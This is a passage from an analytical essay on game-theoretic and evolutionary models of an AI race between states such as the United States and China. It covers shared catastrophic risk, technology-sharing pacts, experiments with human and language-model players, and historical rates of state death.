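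The result would also change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. Suppose the shared cost is 25 if one country accelerates and 45 if both do. Mutual acceleration then gives each country 15, while holding back against an accelerating rival still gives 19. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds a similar shift. It begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

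### A disaster whose size deters no one

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper is a working draft that names no journal. It considers the end of a race, when either of two states could deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V to the state that deploys it. Deployment costs that state I, and a disaster costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

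πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys, and

−(1 − π)D for the state that lets its rival deploy.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. If the system is 80% safe and deployment costs 8, each state wants to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 10.

The result can be a race that both states expect to leave them worse off. With a prize of 20 and a disaster loss of 100, the state that deploys expects −12. That is worse than the 0 it would get if neither state deployed, but better than the −20 it expects if its rival deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this outcome the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 10 to 22.5 if the disaster loss is 50, and from 10 to 35 if the loss is 100. A worse disaster widens the region because it lowers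 the expected payoff from deploying without making either state less willing to deploy.

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND game to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan's states are already racing and each assumes the other will continue. In both models, though, the size of the disaster does not affect the best response to a rival that is certain to race.

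The cancellation is exact only if each state is sure that its rival will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might wait, and that both states get 0 if both wait. If a disaster means a loss of 50 for each state, deploying is better than waiting when the chance that the rival will deploy is above 20%. That threshold rises to 60% for a loss of 100 and to 96% for a loss of 1,000. So if a state has any doubt that its rival will deploy, a large enough potential loss will deter it from deploying.

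Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his nuclear example, holding back preserves the peace, but in his AI example it lets the rival deploy. The contrast therefore depends on his assumptions about the rival as well as on the technology. A nuclear power certain of being attacked would also have less reason to hold back.

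The chance of a disaster still affects whether a state wants to deploy first, even though the disaster's size cancels out. If the system is 80% safe, a state wants to do so only if the prize is worth more than 10. At 40%, the prize has to be worth more than 20, because a less safe system is less likely to deliver it, and that loss falls on the state that deploys the system. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would do little to slow the race. This holds if governments learn from the accident only that a disaster would be worse than they thought. If they also learn that their systems fail more often than they thought, each has a reason of its own to wait.

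A worse disaster can speed up the race if a government believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% safe and the rival's 70%. With a prize of 20 and a disaster loss of 100, the advantage of deploying over letting the rival deploy rises from 8 to 18. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". Both governments can believe this at once, although at most one can be right.

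Tan's main remedy is to add a private cost, a large sum that a state would post before deployment and lose if it deployed without independent safety certification. In his formula for this penalty, if the system is 80% safe, a private cost of 40 raises the prize needed for deployment from 10 to 20. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize would have the same effect. Tan assumes a regulator that could impose the penalty, but rival states have no such regulator.

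### When caution still lowers the risk

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival races. As in the basic model, only the winner's safety matters, but luck gives a state that pauses a chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Roussel and colleagues state that their paper has not been peer reviewed.

The capability lead and the cost of a disaster determine which of four situations the states are in. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck matters little (m = 10 in the earlier notation). It gives the cost of a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

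| Cost of a disaster | Tied | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | Both race |
| **2** | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| **5** | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| **10** | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which both states race "Preemption" and the one in which both pause "Safe Harmony". They call the stag hunt, in which either outcome is stable, "Trust".

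The remaining situation, "Subversion", is possible only when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states race and still wins 62% of the time if only the laggard does. When the harm from a disaster is twice the value of the prize, the leader prefers the safer course. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader may therefore be careful without persuading its rival to do the same.

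The thresholds come from comparing prize and risk, as in the opening example. When two states are tied and the rival pauses, racing adds 0.19 to a state's expected prize and 12 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so the loss from a disaster must be about 1.6 times the prize to deter it. If the rival races, racing adds 0.24 to the expected prize but less than 3 points to the risk, so the loss must be about 8.9 times the prize. More luck lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when m is 5.

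But the state has to be able to win while it pauses. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximize safety, but their formula treats it like racing with full precautions. A government that stopped development could not win unless it restarted in time. If its rival finished instead, the pause would have removed none of the danger, and the size of the disaster would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

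Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would move the game toward a pause. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But a government can sign a declaration without being willing to give up a military advantage, and Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates.

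### How much danger a second racer adds

The next table shows how much a state's decision to race adds to the risk of disaster in each model. The figures for Roussel and colleagues' model are for tied states.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Abraham and colleagues** | The whole risk | Nothing |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | 12 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
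| **Tan** | Not modelled | Nothing |

None of the three measures this quantity for real AI projects. It depends partly on whether a disaster can come from only one system or from several. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, but they note that the loser might still build its own system.

Suppose each racing state's project has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster. A second project then raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. If racing adds 4 units to the second state's expected prize, as in the opening example, a disaster that would bring it a loss of 50 units is enough to deter it. If the rival's project already has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, a second project raises the total risk only to 91%, and the loss would have to exceed 400 units to deter the second state. A state therefore has less reason to be careful the more reckless it thinks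 its rival is.

A government that wants to justify racing has a reason to exaggerate its rival's determination to race. The claim that China will build dangerous AI whatever the United States does makes American restraint look useless, and Chinese advocates of racing could use the same claim about the United States. If either government is undecided, such claims could help cause the race they describe.

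### Whether the race is a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because the reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the leading project before it was finished.

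The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to surpass every rival system, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American project meant to defend the country's democracy could destroy it.

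Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. This conclusion rests on their assumption that states seek security rather than dominance. A state that seeks security gains little by winning a race that its rival never entered, and it still risks losing control of its own system. A government that valued dominance for its own sake might still want to race alone, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

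The best reply, however, comes from the paper's own example, and it applies even to a government that doesn't want dominance. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The American government considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

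In this example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. It would need less confidence if its own project were more dangerous. If war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home together gave the American project a 40% chance of ending in ruin, 60% confidence would be enough. A stag hunt can still end in a race if neither government is confident enough that the other will hold back.

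Katzke and Futerman reply that even imperfect inspections could provide that confidence. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for a superintelligence project, which would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Brundage's doubts about what outsiders can learn from a data centre also apply here.

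### Why a leader might help its rival

If a rival's accident could ruin both states, the leader has a selfish reason to make the rival's technology safer. Suppose the leader's system is completely safe and has a 70% chance of winning. For the leader, winning is worth 80 more than a safe loss, and a disaster is worth 100 less. If the rival wins, its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which the leader could cut to 10% by sharing a safety technique.

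If losing without a disaster counts as zero, the leader's expected value is 50 if it keeps the technique secret and 53 if it shares it. Sharing might also let the rival work faster, but the leader still does better by sharing as long as the rival's chance of winning, which starts at 30%, stays below a third. This assumes that the rival doesn't respond to safer technology by taking greater risks. If the rival's accidents harmed only the rival, the leader would gain nothing from preventing them.

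*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked "preliminary", examines a larger bargain, in which the laggard leaves part of the race in return for technology. In its model, two states do research over many periods and may eventually discover "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research sometimes causes failures that harm both states. The leader can share technology it has already tested, including ways to operate it safely, and the laggard can use it without repeating the leader's mistakes. The model doesn't include spending on safety research.

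Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing. As long as both keep to it, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

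Paying the laggard in cash may not work because of the commitment problem. A laggard that received only cash would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep honouring the pact, at least until the breakthrough.

The pact can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one of the draft's examples, winning the race brings a benefit of 1 per period and losing brings a harm of 4. The pact holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. If the harm from losing is 1, the leader has too little to fear from a race and won't share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

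The pact also depends on the value of ordinary AI advances. If they bring little benefit, a distant laggard gives up research without being offered anything. If they bring a great deal, neither state will forgo the profits of racing, and the pact fails however large the gap between them. Between these extremes, if shared accidents are costly, the leader may be willing to help even a laggard that has almost no chance of catching up, because the laggard's experiments could still harm the leader.

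Stafford and Trager also consider what happens when each side can cheat in secret. A laggard that can hide its research may still keep to the deal if the breakthrough is far off or failures would do serious damage. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But if the leader goes a long time without a discovery, it has nothing new to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The pact may then collapse even if neither side has cheated.

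Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. States without the bomb objected to the draft that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966. The final text of 1968 included a commitment to share technology for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager think the superpowers accepted this partly because several states without the bomb were close enough to building one to be a credible threat.

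The case is suggestive, but historians disagree about how far the treaty was a bargain, and security guarantees also helped persuade some states to forgo nuclear weapons. Some research that Stafford and Trager cite finds that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An AI leader that shared its technology could likewise strengthen a rival that later broke the deal.

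The treaty also required less of its weaker members than an AI pact would require of China or the United States. The nuclear powers already had their weapons, so the other states were not giving up a chance to be first. In the AI model, the laggard lets its rival win, and the leader then has no reason to keep sharing. The laggard might accept this if it expected defeat to be tolerable. A government that feared conquest would want protection that lasted beyond the breakthrough, which the pact doesn't provide.

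## Evolutionary models: which strategy spreads among racing developers

The models so far assume that each player works out its best reply to what it expects its rival to do. Evolutionary game theory makes the much weaker assumption that players in a large group each follow a fixed rule of behaviour, occasionally compare their results with another player's, and may copy that player's rule if it is more successful. Researchers use these models to find the rule that most of the group ends up following, rather than an equilibrium.

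Several studies of AI races build on the model in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). Han and colleagues find that, for a wide range of accident risks, unsafe development spreads even though every player would earn more if all developed AI safely. They write of competition between "businesses, nations and regions". *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of the field, also includes nations among the players.

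### One race and one copying step

Two players race to complete W development steps. A safe player completes one step per round and pays a safety cost, c. An unsafe player pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s > 1. In every round, the players divide a benefit, b, from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first to complete all W steps also wins a much larger prize, B, which players share if they finish together.

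A player that is always unsafe has a probability p of an accident that wipes out everything it has earned but does not affect its rival. The model also includes a chance that others discover unsafe work, in which case the player loses its benefit for that round.

Players can follow one of three strategies:

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

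One example is a race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. The accident risk is 60%, and nobody discovers unsafe work. When a safe player meets an unsafe one, the unsafe player gets 2.4 of the benefit in each round. The safe player gets 1.6, which leaves 0.6 after the safety cost.

The unsafe player finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize adds 150 per round to its payoff. It has a 40% chance of avoiding an accident, so its expected payoff is about 61 per round. The next table gives the average payoff per round for each pairing.

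| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe player** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe player** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the players do not reason about it. Suppose that half of a group of 100 are safe, half are unsafe, and everyone races against everyone else. Safe players earn about 26 on average and unsafe players about 46. A player then compares itself with another and copies it with probability

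1 / [1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff))].

The number β measures how strongly players respond to differences in success. With β at 0.1, a safe player that compares itself with an unsafe one switches strategy 89% of the time, versus 11% for an unsafe player that compares itself with a safe one.

Over many such steps, unsafe play takes over and the average payoff falls from 51 to 31. Nothing in the process prevents this, because each player compares itself with others in the same group, not with a group in which everyone plays safe. Strategies spread by imitation, so no player has to be eliminated. This is convenient for modeling states, which rarely cease to exist.

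### When unsafe play spreads although safety would pay more

In a short race, the prize is so large that the benefits and costs of each round hardly matter. Measured in units of B/W, two safe players then get 1/2 each and two unsafe players get (1 − p)s/2 each. Safety is better for all if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe player gets 1/2 from a safe opponent and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets (1 − p)s from a safe opponent and (1 − p)s/2 from an unsafe one. The safe total is larger only if

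p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In a large group, the strategy with the larger total is more likely to take over. When s is 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, unsafe play spreads even though all players would be better off if everyone were safe.

| Accident risk | Game between two players | Better for all | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **33% to 67%** | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
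| **67% to 78%** | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Above 78%** | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe |

The names of these games and the line at 67% follow from Han and colleagues' payoffs, though their paper states neither. In the third row, a single unsafe player in a safe group does worse than the others. At a risk of 70%, it earns about 46 and they earn about 50. But players sometimes copy a less successful rule by chance, and once unsafe players make up about 19% of the group, they earn more than the safe ones. Safe players in an unsafe group would have to reach 81% of the group before they earned more.

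With five players in each race, the lower limit stays at 33%, but unsafe play spreads at higher risks than in smaller races, up to 94%, because a larger race is more likely to include at least one unsafe player that wins the prize.

The lower limit depends on how the model counts time. Two unsafe players finish in two-thirds of the time, and because the model averages payoffs per round, an earlier prize counts as a larger one. If players cared only about their total payoff, safety would be better for all at any level of risk, and unsafe play would spread at risks up to 67%, whatever the speed advantage. That assumption may fit two rival governments better, since they care about who finishes first and may gain little if both finish sooner.

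"Better for all" also refers only to the players. Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm when the accident risk is low, because it would slow profitable innovation. That warning assumes that accidents harm no one outside the race.

### Long races and well-connected players

Conditional safety makes almost no difference in a short race. A player that starts safe and then copies an unsafe opponent falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize.

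In a race of a million steps, the same prize adds only about 0.01 per round, so which strategy does better depends on the ordinary benefits. Two safe players earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe players earn 2 each if they avoid accidents. Safety is therefore better for all only when the accident risk is above 50%. Conditionally safe players lose very little from their one slow round, and they spread once the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the problem is reversed, since safety spreads even though unsafe players would earn more. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in such a race.

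This conclusion relies on a questionable part of the payoff formula. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one plays unsafe from the second round on, but the formula assigns it no accident risk. If that player faced the same risk as its opponent, conditional safety would spread only above 50%, and there would be no excess safety to correct.

Monitoring is also much more effective in long races. If others have an even chance of discovering unsafe work in each round, always-safe play spreads at any level of accident risk. In a short race, the same monitoring has almost no effect, because a developer who is caught loses only a few rounds of benefits, which are trivial compared with the prize. Inspections would deter unsafe work in a decisive race between states only if the penalty were comparable to the value of winning.

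*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that every player races against every other. In its simulations, players race only against those they are connected to, and add up their payoffs from all these races. If everyone has the same number of connections, the results barely change. If a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe play becomes less common. It is still a problem in short races, but under a narrower range of conditions.

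The best-connected players have the most influence because they take part in more races, earn more in total and attract more imitators. With the payoffs in the first table, such a player earns 51 per race if its neighbours copy it in being safe, but only 31 if they copy it in being unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that making a few of these players always safe can move much of the network towards safety. This effect largely disappears when the model divides each player's payoff by its number of connections.

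These network models are weak evidence that a careful United States would make China careful. Their players differ in how many rivals they have, not in capability. A safe player with many rivals can lose to one unsafe rival and still look successful because of its other races, but this no longer holds if one race matters far more than the rest.

### How people play the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played a version of this game for money, each as a company in one race against an anonymous competitor. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

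A safe choice moved the player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but an accident could then wipe out all the winner's earnings from the race. The chance of an accident rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

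| Maximum accident risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe choices by participants** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **Prediction with strong copying** | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The planned comparison of the groups at 60% and 90% showed no difference between them. Participants' attitudes to risk, which were tested separately, did not predict unsafe play either. At a maximum risk of 90%, participants chose the unsafe option more than half the time, although two players who were always unsafe would expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both were always safe.

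The clearest pattern was that the odds of a participant playing unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This resembles the conditional strategies in the model, but the analysis was not planned in advance and does not establish that the opponent's choice caused the participant's.

The link between being behind and unsafe play is much more fragile than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the link is barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and being ahead goes with more unsafe play. The experiment does not test whether unsafe play spreads through a population, because each participant played one race and could not see which strategies had worked for other pairs. The predictions that *Humans Are More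 Diverse* reports, shown in the table's bottom row, are far from what people did. The researchers get closer to the data by assuming that players respond only weakly to success and often switch strategies at random.

### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares the human participants with seven language models that played the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even a model with a near-human average did not reproduce the variety of human play. A search for common sequences of moves found eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

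The language models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. In the models that received the full set of descriptions, describing the company's executive as the most risk-loving rather than the most cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, so a model can make a series of sensible-looking moves without being able to follow the game.

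### What small stakes can tell us about governments

The human results are only slightly more relevant to governments. Participants could lose only a few pounds, could not talk to their opponent and had no advisers, voters or generals to answer to. Higher stakes could make players more or less cautious, because they make an accident worse and may also make defeat worse. Losing in the experiment meant only missing a bonus, so the results are weak evidence of how players who fear subjugation would behave.

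The tendency to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves is the most likely to carry over to rival states. According to the paper, similar conditional strategies are common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But participants saw every move their opponent made, whereas a government often has to guess how careful its rival is being. A false report that a rival is cutting corners could set off the same response as a true one.

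### Making the accident shared

The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that successful AI developers face more individual risks, whereas everyone bears the risk of climate change. This argument fits two rival states less well than it fits a company whose product fails.

Han and colleagues also test a version in which an unsafe player's accident wipes out its safe rival's earnings. In short races, both limits stay the same because the safe player has already lost the prize and can lose only its small earnings per round.

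A country still has a great deal to lose after losing a race, so the bottom two rows of the next table show the model with an added loss, equal to the prize, whenever there is an accident. The speed advantage is again 1.5.

| What an accident does | Safety is better for all above | Unsafe play spreads up to |
|---|---|---|
| **Wipes out the unsafe player's earnings** | 33% | 78% |
| **Also wipes out a safe rival's earnings** | 33% | 78% |
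| **Adds a loss for the unsafe player only** | 11% | 33% |
| **Adds the same loss for both players** | 11% | 47% |

The added loss makes unsafe play less attractive in both cases, but it deters less when it is shared. A safe player then also suffers from its rival's accidents, so it looks less successful and fewer players imitate it.

These figures assume that two unsafe players create no more danger than one. If each unsafe player instead brought a separate risk of ruining both, and there were no added loss, safety would be better for all when that risk was above 18%, but unsafe play would still spread at risks up to 71%.

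In long races, unsafe play becomes more common when rivals share the harm from an accident, even without an added loss. Conditional safety then spreads only when the risk is above 50%, instead of 25%, because safe players bear part of the harm from their rivals' accidents.

### Too few states to copy

The limits of 33% and 78% also assume a large population, and the main examples in *To regulate or not* use 100 players. The paper's equations for smaller groups raise the upper limit to about 81% with ten players and 85% with five. With two players, safe play is favoured in a short race only if an accident is almost certain.

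In a large group, safe players race against one another and earn 51 per round, which gives others a reason to copy them. With only two players, one of them unsafe, the safe player earns 0.6 and can compare itself only with the rival that beat it. Players who copy whoever is more successful then respond only to relative success, even if both would earn more by being safe.

The United States and China are much closer to this case than to a population of 100. Each could learn from other countries, but few of them have competed at the frontier of AI. Copying also requires results from finished races, and the AI race is still under way.

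## How rarely states die, and what that does to selection

Governments can copy a successful strategy only if there are finished races to learn from, but elimination can change the mix of states without them. If reckless states conquered careful ones often enough, most of the remaining states would be reckless, even if no government ever imitated another. The mix changes faster when states die more often, and it shifts toward caution if reckless states die at a higher rate than careful ones.

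### The case for selection

The strongest form of the argument starts from the fact that no world government protects a state that falls behind. A state that slows its weapons or AI programmes for safety gives up some of the power it needs to keep invaders out. A few careful states may survive through luck or geography, but over the generations more of them fall than reckless ones. Leaders don't have to understand any of this, because a government that cuts corners out of vanity survives as well as one that does so by calculation. Persuading today's governments to be careful would then achieve little in the long run, since more reckless states would replace them.

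The reasoning draws on Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which explains relations between states largely by the absence of any authority above them. Waltz relies on selection rather than assuming that states are rational. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) describes this "process of selection" as one in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and the others "fall by the wayside".

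But Waltz expected this process to work against reckless states. In his theory, a state that accumulates too much power provokes others to arm or ally against it, so a sensible state tries to keep its position rather than dominate. Mearsheimer lists four great powers that tried to dominate their regions and lost: Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany. Aggression has also sometimes succeeded, and his example is Bismarck, whose three wars between 1864 and 1870 turned Prussia into a more powerful German state.

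None of these cases shows how carelessness with technology affects a state's chances of survival. A government that is timid towards its neighbours can be reckless in its laboratories, and Waltz's theory is mainly about how states treat each other. Still, the record gives little reason to presume that competition between states favours those that take the greatest risks.

Waltz also thought that great powers had often behaved foolishly. Mearsheimer objects that a theory that cannot predict what great powers do is unlikely to predict the results of their actions. Their frequent foolishness also suggests that selection is slow, because few foolish states should be left if rivals had been eliminating them for centuries. One likely reason they survive, which Waltz himself noted, is that few states die, while many firms do.

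### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Fazal counts some occupations as violent state deaths even without annexation, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in total. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The world then had about 65 states, roughly a third as many as now, so about 0.5% of states disappeared each year. The violent rate would be slightly lower if some of those states disappeared peacefully.

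A state facing that rate every year would have had only about an even chance of surviving from 1816 to 1945. Small countries in the nineteenth century had good reason to fear conquest.

Violent state death has become rare since 1945. Fazal mentions only a handful of cases, such as North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and the two American occupations. If five states died between 1946 and 2022, out of an average of perhaps 150, the yearly rate would be about 0.04%. The five is illustrative, but even ten deaths would leave the rate far below its earlier level.

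Firms close much more often than states die. Roughly one business in ten closes in most years, according to official statistics in the United States and Britain. Most of these businesses are small, and some close because the owner retires, so the figure exaggerates how often competition destroys a large technology company. The closure rate is still about 20 times the death rate for states before 1945 and 250 times the illustrative rate since.

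### How long elimination would take

Suppose that half the states in the world are careful and half are reckless, and that careful states die more often. Each year, the ratio of reckless to careful states grows by the factor

(1 − death rate of reckless states) / (1 − death rate of careful states).

For reckless states to make up 90% of the total, the ratio of reckless to careful states has to rise from 1 to 9. The table shows how long this takes under two assumptions. Under the first, only careful states die, which favours the selection argument as much as possible. Under the second, careful states die twice as often as reckless ones. The death rates in the first column are averages across all states at the start.

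| Yearly death rate | Only careful ones die | Careful ones die twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms, 10%** | 10 years | 30 years |
| **States before 1945, 0.5%** | 220 years | 660 years |
| **States since 1945, 0.04%** | 2,700 years | 8,200 years |

Selection could reshape an industry within a few decades. Reshaping the population of states would take longer than the time since 1816, even at the earlier death rate and even if only careful states died.

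The true figures for states are probably higher still. According to Fazal, about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, often because their people resisted foreign rule. If only half of all deaths are permanent, the 220-year figure rises to about 440.

New states also slow selection. The number of states has roughly tripled, and nothing suggests that the new ones inherited their attitude to risk from the longest-surviving states. If a new state replaced each one that died, and was equally likely to be careful or reckless, the reckless share would never rise above two-thirds even if careful states died twice as often as reckless ones.

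### Which states die

These calculations assume that caution causes states to die, but research on state death points mainly to location. Fazal (2004) argues in *State Death in the International System* that the most vulnerable states are buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength from it. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to, which is the commitment problem again.

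Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it ceased to exist as an independent state for more than a century. Paraguay lost its independence in 1870 after a war against Argentina and Brazil, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia on the peninsula. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and changing norms about conquest.

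Diplomatic recognition also mattered for survival. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial agreements with colonial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, a slight that Fazal says often preceded invasion.

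If location decides which states die, careful and reckless states die at the same rate, so elimination favours neither, however many states disappear. But the buffer explanation is open to question. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) examines whether territorial disagreements both turn states into buffers and lead to their deaths. If so, policy could affect survival, because a government has some control over which territorial claims it pursues. The relevant policy would still be how a state handles its borders, which is weak evidence of how carefully it tests its technology.

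In an AI race, the states most exposed to conquest might not be the ones racing. If the rivalry between the United States and China made conquest more common, the first victims could be smaller buffer states between them, most of which have little influence over how carefully anyone builds AI. Their deaths would not select for recklessness in the United States or China.

### Conquest after 1945

Fazal attributes the fall in state death largely to a norm against taking territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted this norm at the end of the First World War, and states wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919 and the United Nations Charter in 1945. Nuclear weapons also helped by making war between great powers more dangerous, as did trade, which let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing them.

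States also found other ways to control their neighbours. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government but claimed no Hungarian territory. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it did claim some disputed islands.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*, uses more comprehensive data and doubts that the norm caused much of the change in conquest. He agrees that attempts to conquer whole states declined, but finds that attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies recognized. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. More recent attackers tend to seize a small region, often one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war. Altman concludes that states now avoid the kinds of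 aggression likely to start a war, and that conquest changed because war declined.

The disagreement affects how long the low death rate might last. If a norm keeps states alive, its collapse could bring conquest back. If the danger of war keeps them alive, they remain protected as long as attackers expect heavy losses, and would lose that protection if a new technology led attackers to expect an easy victory.

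Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the clearest challenge to the norm against conquest. Fazal wrote in the war's first months that the effect on the norm would depend on how far Russia went and how other countries responded. A puppet government in Kyiv would not strictly break the norm, but annexing the whole country would badly damage it. If other countries failed to enforce the norm, she expected states bordering great powers to face the greatest danger.

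If states again died as often as they did from 1816 to 1945, selection would be more than ten times faster than at the postwar rate, but it would still take centuries to change a population of states.

### Why great powers are the hardest case

Elimination needs many cases to select reliably. With only two leading states, one state's death might result from bad luck or geography and provide little evidence about the value of caution. It would also end the process, because the survivor would have no comparable rival left.

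Such a death is unlikely within the period most people have in mind when they discuss an AI race. If two powers each had the postwar death rate of 0.04% a year, the chance that at least one would die within 20 years would be about 1.6%. At the earlier rate of 0.5%, it would be about 18%. These rates describe all states, and both powers have defences that most of the states that died lacked.

Nuclear weapons are the most important of these defences. As Fearon argues, they make even a much weaker country very dangerous to invade. No one has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, so a nuclear superpower can disappear without an invasion. But no rival took control of its foreign policy, and excessive caution in developing technology did not cause the breakup.

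The norm against conquest protects great powers less directly. Fazal notes that the norm is hard to maintain when a great power is determined to break it, and that other countries did not band together to drive Russia out of Ukraine as they had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. She points out that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq and has nuclear weapons. That power and those weapons would also discourage an attack on Russia itself.

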